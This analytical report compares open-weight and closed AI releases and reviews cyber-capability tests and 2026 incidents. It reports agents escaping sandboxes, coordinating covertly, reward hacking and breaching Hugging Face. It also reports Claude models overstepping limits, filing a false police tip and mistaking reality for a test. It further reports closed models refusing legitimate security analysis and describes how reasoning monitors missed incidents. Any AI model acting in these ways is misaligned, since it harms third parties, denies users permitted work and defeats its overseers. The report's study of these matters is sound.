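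- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, through measures such as better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues intend this as an overall judgement and give no formula or number. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years if defences improve. They don't resolve whose resilience counts, which matters because a downloadable model reaches every country on the same day, including those with the weakest defences.

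Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four types. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. The largest frontier models are expensive to run and alter, which leaves the hardest modifications to the better-equipped groups. But Tse and colleagues point out that those groups can publish what they make, and ordinary users can then download it.

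They argue from this that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than closed ones. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model get the same score on a test of hacking skill. The closed developer can block some dangerous requests and ban some of the people who make them, so attackers can use only part of the model's skill. Attackers can use all of the open-weight model's skill, plus whatever fine-tuning adds. If the acceptable level of harm is the same for both models, the open-weight developer has to set its threshold at a lower score.

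The logic is sound, but the open threshold should be much lower than the closed one only if closed services' filters and bans stop most attackers. If attackers usually get through, it should be only slightly lower. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards on hosted models can also fail, for example when customers fine-tune away their refusals. They also suggest that open thresholds could rise over time if outside researchers use the weights to find and fix problems. They do not estimate either effect, so two developers could apply the framework to the same model in good faith and reach different decisions.

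The final step sorts a model into one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers an interface while it considers publishing the weights |
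| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can keep a model there for years behind identity checks and filters, but an open-weight developer can use those controls only until it publishes the weights. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, Tse and colleagues can propose only measures for others to take, such as hosts and defenders.

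The framework also matches the amount of testing to the model's position relative to the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the best closed ones should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort, but because the frontier keeps advancing, a model well behind it in 2027 may be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. Tse and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

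### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Tse and colleagues give one real case of staged release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the weights because the model's hacking ability had risen, and that rise was only partly accidental. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but its ability to turn them into working attacks, called exploits, rose more than the company had intended.

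Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that Z.ai said it had added one system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and further training to teach the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

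Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He is well placed to know, but his organisation later wrote the November framework with Z.ai, and he gave feedback on it.

Z.ai had a serious argument for publishing, which was that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams need strong defensive tools, and a few closed providers should not decide who gets them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations, so most of the world's programmers will never have access to it. Z.ai announced a programme, Open Source Shield, to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its model. Hugging Face's experience in July supported Z.ai's argument, because the company had used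 GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Delaying release can give the developer time to test the model and defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is enough for a good deal of testing but short for repairs, which somebody has to write, check, distribute and install. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, had been running for about five months by late September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit it with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

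The delay may not have covered the whole model family either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had yet to release the main model's weights but had already published those of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. The smaller model's weights came under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

The main model's licence is stricter, since it requires the largest companies that sell access to pass a security review. noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* adds that Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, and that companies which only build the model into a product for end users are exempt. The condition therefore applies to a few very large cloud companies, which already know their customers and have security staff. It adds no check on small hosts with lax rules or on criminals who run the model on rented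 machines.

### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, three weeks after the weights were released. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a longer gap on a different index. CAISI's comparison included some American models that only vetted users could access, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

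Anthropic published its own tests on September 29, and the security firm Irregular followed. The table combines their main results with the scores Z.ai announced in August.

| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: average progress towards a working attack | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
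| Z.ai | Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program, in 100 tasks | 4 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage simulated attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

The two ExploitBench rows appear to conflict because they measure different things. Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only attacks that worked from beginning to end. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier, while Z.ai used the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic's figures therefore make its Chinese competitor look closer to the frontier than Z.ai's own figures do. Together the rows suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good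 as the best closed models at finding flaws but clearly behind the newest ones at exploiting them.

Benchmarks don't measure how much a person has to contribute, so Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. The model worked for about a day, and the researcher spent less than an hour on it. In a second test, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a working attack from two flaws that were already public. That took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for, so the experiments are better evidence of how much time experts save than of what a beginner could achieve. Anthropic reported the browser flaws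 to the browser's maintainers, and a defender with the same model could have found them with as little effort.

Fasano and colleagues also found that people could bypass or remove GLM-5.3's safeguards cheaply. The techniques they tried did not work on Claude with its safeguards in place. Some of that difference comes from the form of release, since nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. In July, CAISI's assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, found signs that it resisted hostile prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models did, but warned that people who run such models themselves can still get round the safeguards (NIST, 2026). Z.ai therefore had a public warning a month before it announced GLM-5.3.

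Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to the kind of ability that Z.ai gave away. It also wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3 and its successors, which could slow its rivals. These are reasons to look for confirmation elsewhere, and some exists. Anthropic said its capability results broadly matched those of CAISI, which has no product to sell but belongs to a government that competes with China. GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

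Z.ai did not immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's findings. The closest it has come to a public answer is the November framework, in which Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and say that the weights came out only after safety evaluations were complete. That passage doesn't mention CAISI's and Anthropic's findings or specify a result that would have kept the weights private.

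Under the framework, a full release belongs in the green zone only if the risk from uncensored versions is also broadly acceptable. Z.ai may have tested an uncensored version and been satisfied, or decided that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk. Its model card reports scores on 16 benchmarks but none for an altered version of the model, so outsiders can't judge whether two weeks of testing justified the decision to publish.

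## Problems that keeping weights closed does not solve

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. The model behind most of the attack was fully closed, because OpenAI never meant to release it and only a few employees used it. Keeping weights private stops outsiders from altering a model, but it doesn't make the model do what its developer intends, and it leaves most of the evidence about the model's behaviour with the developer.

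### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. It left out the filters that customers face because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI give this sequence:

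- May: During training, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. By May 26 some had used the same service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity.
- June 27: A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- July 4 to 7: The agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the agents' access and resumed its hacking tests. The leaders handling the problem did not grasp that agents had been communicating on a large scale.
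- July 8: Agents got onto the internet again and set up a new message board.
- July 10 to 13: They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.
- July 13 to 19: Agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines.
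- July 19 to 21: A security alert prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day.

Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

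Most of these agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents called the attack unethical and left the board, but over 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

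Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff first tried using closed models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused much of the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house.

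The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI had the means to catch the agents earlier. It already used software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the incident. In a later test, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A closed developer can apply such protections to every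 copy of its model, but OpenAI had not done so for these tests.

### Unintended actions by Claude

The breach led Anthropic to begin reviewing logs of its hacking tests on July 23, and the company stopped all such tests the same day. It disclosed three incidents a week later and a fourth on September 9. In each case, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

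Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further cases, which the company considers much less serious. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after the public tool it needed returned an error. An unreleased model submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy. Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the usual fee, once during a test and once while an Anthropic researcher was using it for ordinary work.

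The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a site run by the Philadelphia police, concerned an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

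The tip went to the site's spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to dates in Search Engine Journal and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, began changing its training, notified the government agencies whose sites were involved and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world effects as minimal. In Philadelphia, the police site's checks kept them minimal, since Anthropic didn't know about the tip for ten weeks.

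| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a hacking test | January | August | September 9 |
| Three other Claude models in hacking tests | April onwards | After July 23 | July 30 |
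| Claude's false murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |

A closed developer can record everything its model does on its servers, but someone has to review the records. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 logs. Its second search covered about 481 million.

### Unintended goals and tests that miss them

In reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for results, a model can earn the reward in ways the developer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the grading code, became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model. The cheating sometimes worked, so training reinforced it. The resulting tendency is in the weights whether or not the developer publishes them. The Decoder's *After Hugging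 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an AI research organisation, has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

Developers test for such tendencies before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios. The model had repeatedly written that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative.

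Reading a model's answers is not enough to detect strategic planning or concealment. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of both that did not always appear in its answers.

In the Python incident, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake of treating the real internet as a test. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original log, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. In a simulation of the incident built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80%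 of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the situation was simulated, so the 30% figure may be weak evidence of how they would act on real systems.

An undetected fault is more serious in an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct copies that are already in use. But any well-equipped laboratory can look inside an open-weight model for signs that it can distinguish tests from ordinary use. With a closed model, only the developer and those it invites can do that.

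### Use inside the company before release

Developers use their newest models internally before customers get them. Internal agents may write code, run experiments and handle passwords, often with fewer protections than a paying customer's agent has. One of Anthropic's risk reports considers the threat of a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access and were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

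Controls on release don't apply before a model is released, even if the developer plans to publish the weights. Meta, which publishes some of its models, has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before deployment. Outsiders can eventually test a model once its weights are published, but they may never get to test one that is only used internally.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another about two months later, so an occasional assessment can't replace continuous monitoring.

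OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluations where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing around it was real.

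### Stolen weights

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses the same controls over the stolen copy as it would by publishing the weights. It can't filter or monitor requests, ban the user, or repair or withdraw the copy.

A theft could be less harmful than publication if the thief is a government that keeps the model to itself, but it could be worse in other ways. A developer that never planned to publish has less reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or to make the safeguards hard to remove. Defenders don't get a copy of the stolen model, and they may not know that anyone has it. Companies also keep test versions without the usual safety training, and a thief who took one would have no refusals to remove.

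Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed thefts, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would avoid detection and a victim might keep quiet. The July breach is more recent evidence about security inside a leading company. OpenAI's agents held administrator access to a research cluster, and the company discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. It then moved the weights of the internal model's family into restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

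This doesn't show that an outsider could have taken the weights. The agents started inside OpenAI's research environment, with computing power the company supplied, and companies can guard weights more closely than a test cluster. Anthropic, for example, ran its hacking tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. But a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could also start inside, by recruiting an employee or breaking into an employee's account. Keeping weights closed benefits the public only while the developer's security holds, and outsiders can't inspect that security.

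### Whether open release makes loss of control worse

Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The incidents of 2026 fit that view. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped or overstepped their limits while the developers held the weights, and the causes the companies identified, such as rewarding models for cheating and isolating tests badly, have nothing to do with publishing weights.

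A count of known incidents can't show how often open-weight agents misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic reconstructed their incidents from their own logs. When an agent runs on downloaded weights, any logs are on someone else's computer, not the developer's, and that person may not read them or report what they show. There would probably be few reported cases even if open-weight agents often misbehaved.

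The two kinds of release differ more clearly after something has gone wrong. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down the work that used the internal model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model. On July 29 it shut down a version it had overlooked, so the recall took nine days from the discovery even within one company. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have switched off only its own copies, and a corrected version would have reached only the people who chose to install it.

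Tse and colleagues accept the premises of this argument. They list an ability to game monitoring among the flaws that can spread from an open model to the products built on it, and a tendency to break out of test environments would spread in the same way. Their framework also adopts risk thresholds from its predecessor, including ones that cover loss of control, so it is hard to justify leaving loss of control out of the list of risks.

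Publishing a model's weights also removes an obstacle to a runaway agent copying itself. A closed model can keep running outside its developer's control only if its weights leave the company. An open-weight model's weights are already on public websites, so an agent with internet access could download them and start new copies. The agent would still need powerful computers, and for the largest models a cloud company might notice the bill or the unusual activity.

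Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to think the danger added by open weights is limited. It accepts that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model (make it reliably pursue the intended goals), because anyone can retrain it. But it estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead. If closed models were well aligned by the time open ones became dangerous, their developers would have those months to warn others and prepare, and would have stronger models to defend with. The argument depends on the length of the lead, which is about three months by Raschka's measure, and on closed developers solving alignment first, which the essay says nobody yet knows how to do.

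As far as anyone knows, open release doesn't make a model more likely to act against its instructions. But it does make a model that does so harder to stop. Tse and colleagues' claim is reasonable about the likelihood of such behavior, but too weak to justify ignoring the difficulty of stopping it.

### Who can check a closed developer's account

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible and from outsiders they gave access to. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted logs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they were free to describe the terms, and they write that they noted any important removals.

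The reviewers agreed to examine only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The earlier problems in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation were out of scope. The review therefore focused on what the agents did, and much less on what OpenAI's staff did, such as letting a suspicious run continue in June.

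Anthropic's reports show why outside checks matter. In July the company wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders could hardly have made it, because it relied on rerunning the models from the original logs and examining their internal activity. The company has since published the Mythos 5 log and given METR broad access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

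METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse the training data. Publishing the weights would let everyone run the models, but it wouldn't provide the training data or the records of what a model did inside the company. If one of Z.ai's agents had escaped a test during the training of GLM-5.3, outsiders who downloaded the weights would have no log of it.

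### Dependence on a few providers

Customers of a closed service depend on the provider's decisions, as Hugging Face discovered during an attack. The company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model ready to run on one's own machines before an emergency.

Other security workers have had the same problem. SC Media quotes one at the firm Suzu Labs who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code. He can use it only until Anthropic retires it. SC Media also reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to Claude Mythos and Fable because of Mythos's hacking ability, so customers can lose access to a closed model through a government's decision as well as the provider's.

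The White House adviser David Sacks has called the leading closed laboratories a duopoly in revenue from AI models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. He was arguing against limits on open models, but market concentration is a concern whether or not one accepts that argument. When a few companies supply most users, one company's mistaken filter or suspended service affects a large share of them at once.

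A closed provider could reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance and restricting approved teams less. That would help large companies more than small ones, and the provider would still decide who qualified. With open weights, defenders don't need a provider's approval if they can afford the machines, but they may become dependent in a different way. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American model had attacked an American company, which turned to a Chinese model for its defence. Z.ai can't take GLM-5.2 back, but Hugging Face relies on Z.ai or another developer to publish a successor.

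### Which problems belong to which kind of release

Problems specific to open release:

- Anyone can remove the safeguards trained into the weights and share the result.
- The developer can't monitor other people's copies, force them to install a fix or withdraw them.
- A runaway agent could obtain its own model's weights without stealing them.

Problems specific to closure, or worse under it:

- Outsiders can examine only what the developer shows them.
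- Customers can lose access, or have legitimate work blocked, by decisions they don't control.
- Theft can remove the developer's controls without the public knowing. An open-weight developer faces this risk only until it publishes.

Problems common to both:

- Training can produce a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend.
- Models that recognise tests make safety results less reliable.
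- Developers use powerful models internally before outsiders can test them.
- The public rarely sees the training data or the records of what a model did during development.

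## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When a closed model gains a dangerous new ability, its developer's filters, monitoring and bans limit who can use it and for what. Those limits lose much of their value once someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The time between the two releases is the capability gap. AISI calls it preparation time because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally strong model without those controls.

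In 2024, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year, according to an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported this estimate and added that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Estimates from 2026 mostly fall between two and ten months.

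The gap gives time to prepare only to the extent that closed developers' safeguards prevent misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system tested, although the effort needed to exploit them varied. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for some kinds of request. Dangerous abilities are therefore harder to misuse while only closed models have them, but some attackers may already have access.

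### How researchers measure the gap

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind are open models* (2026) does this at many score levels, usually five percentage points apart. OpenAI's closed o1-preview passed several of these levels on September 12, 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on January 20, 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

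This method measures the gap in hindsight. If a closed developer made a huge leap tomorrow, the measured gap would stay the same until an open-weight model caught up, perhaps a year later. Defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed one, which nobody can measure until it happens.

The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate their scores. But part of the difference could come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

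The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, which reduces the influence of any single test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the index to compare the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. The open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

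A small error in a model's score can change the estimated gap by months. In their data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, on November 18, 2025. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score were 150, it would only match GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, and the gap would be more than eight months. If its true score were 155, it would match Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the gap would be two and a half months. Averaging over many models reduces the effect of such errors, but an estimate for one model can easily be off by a few months.

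Long simulated tasks test whether a model can complete a whole job. METR, for example, measures a task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. These tests are closer to a real attack than exam questions are, but each run is expensive, so researchers use fewer tasks. The results also depend on how much text the model may read and write. When Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per hacking task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. It also found that the length of task had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle hacking tasks about half as long as closed models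 could at the same date.

### The UK study of July 2026

AISI has published the most detailed comparison of hacking ability. It gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight required at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task.

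GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark reads the V4-Pro result less generously, placing the model between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. Date matching treats a model that falls between two others as equal to the newer one, so it gives the shorter gap.

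AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

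GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer might fix the second problem with better software around the model. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

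A full run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These figures exaggerate V4-Pro's advantage because they cover the whole run whether or not the attack succeeded. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. An attacker with many routine jobs might reasonably prefer a cheaper model with older abilities.

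AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. A bigger limitation is that the closed models that the open-weight models matched predate April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

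### Kimi K3's uneven abilities

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, seemed at first to have almost closed the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5 on a general measure and found that it cost about a third as much per task.

A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. At ExploitBench's highest stage, an attacker can run any code on the target.

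| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the highest stage, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% average and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which describes the assessment's charts.

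Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker can keep trying against a small company whose network nobody is monitoring and may need only one success, so average scores can understate the danger. Failed attempts might expose the attacker if the company has working alarms.

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than usual because it is based only on ExploitBench.

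The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been so much weaker at hacking because of distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about them. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to do well on popular benchmarks. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The weakness did not protect the public for long, because GLM-5.3 was completing some ExploitBench attacks within weeks.

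### Why the latest estimates differ

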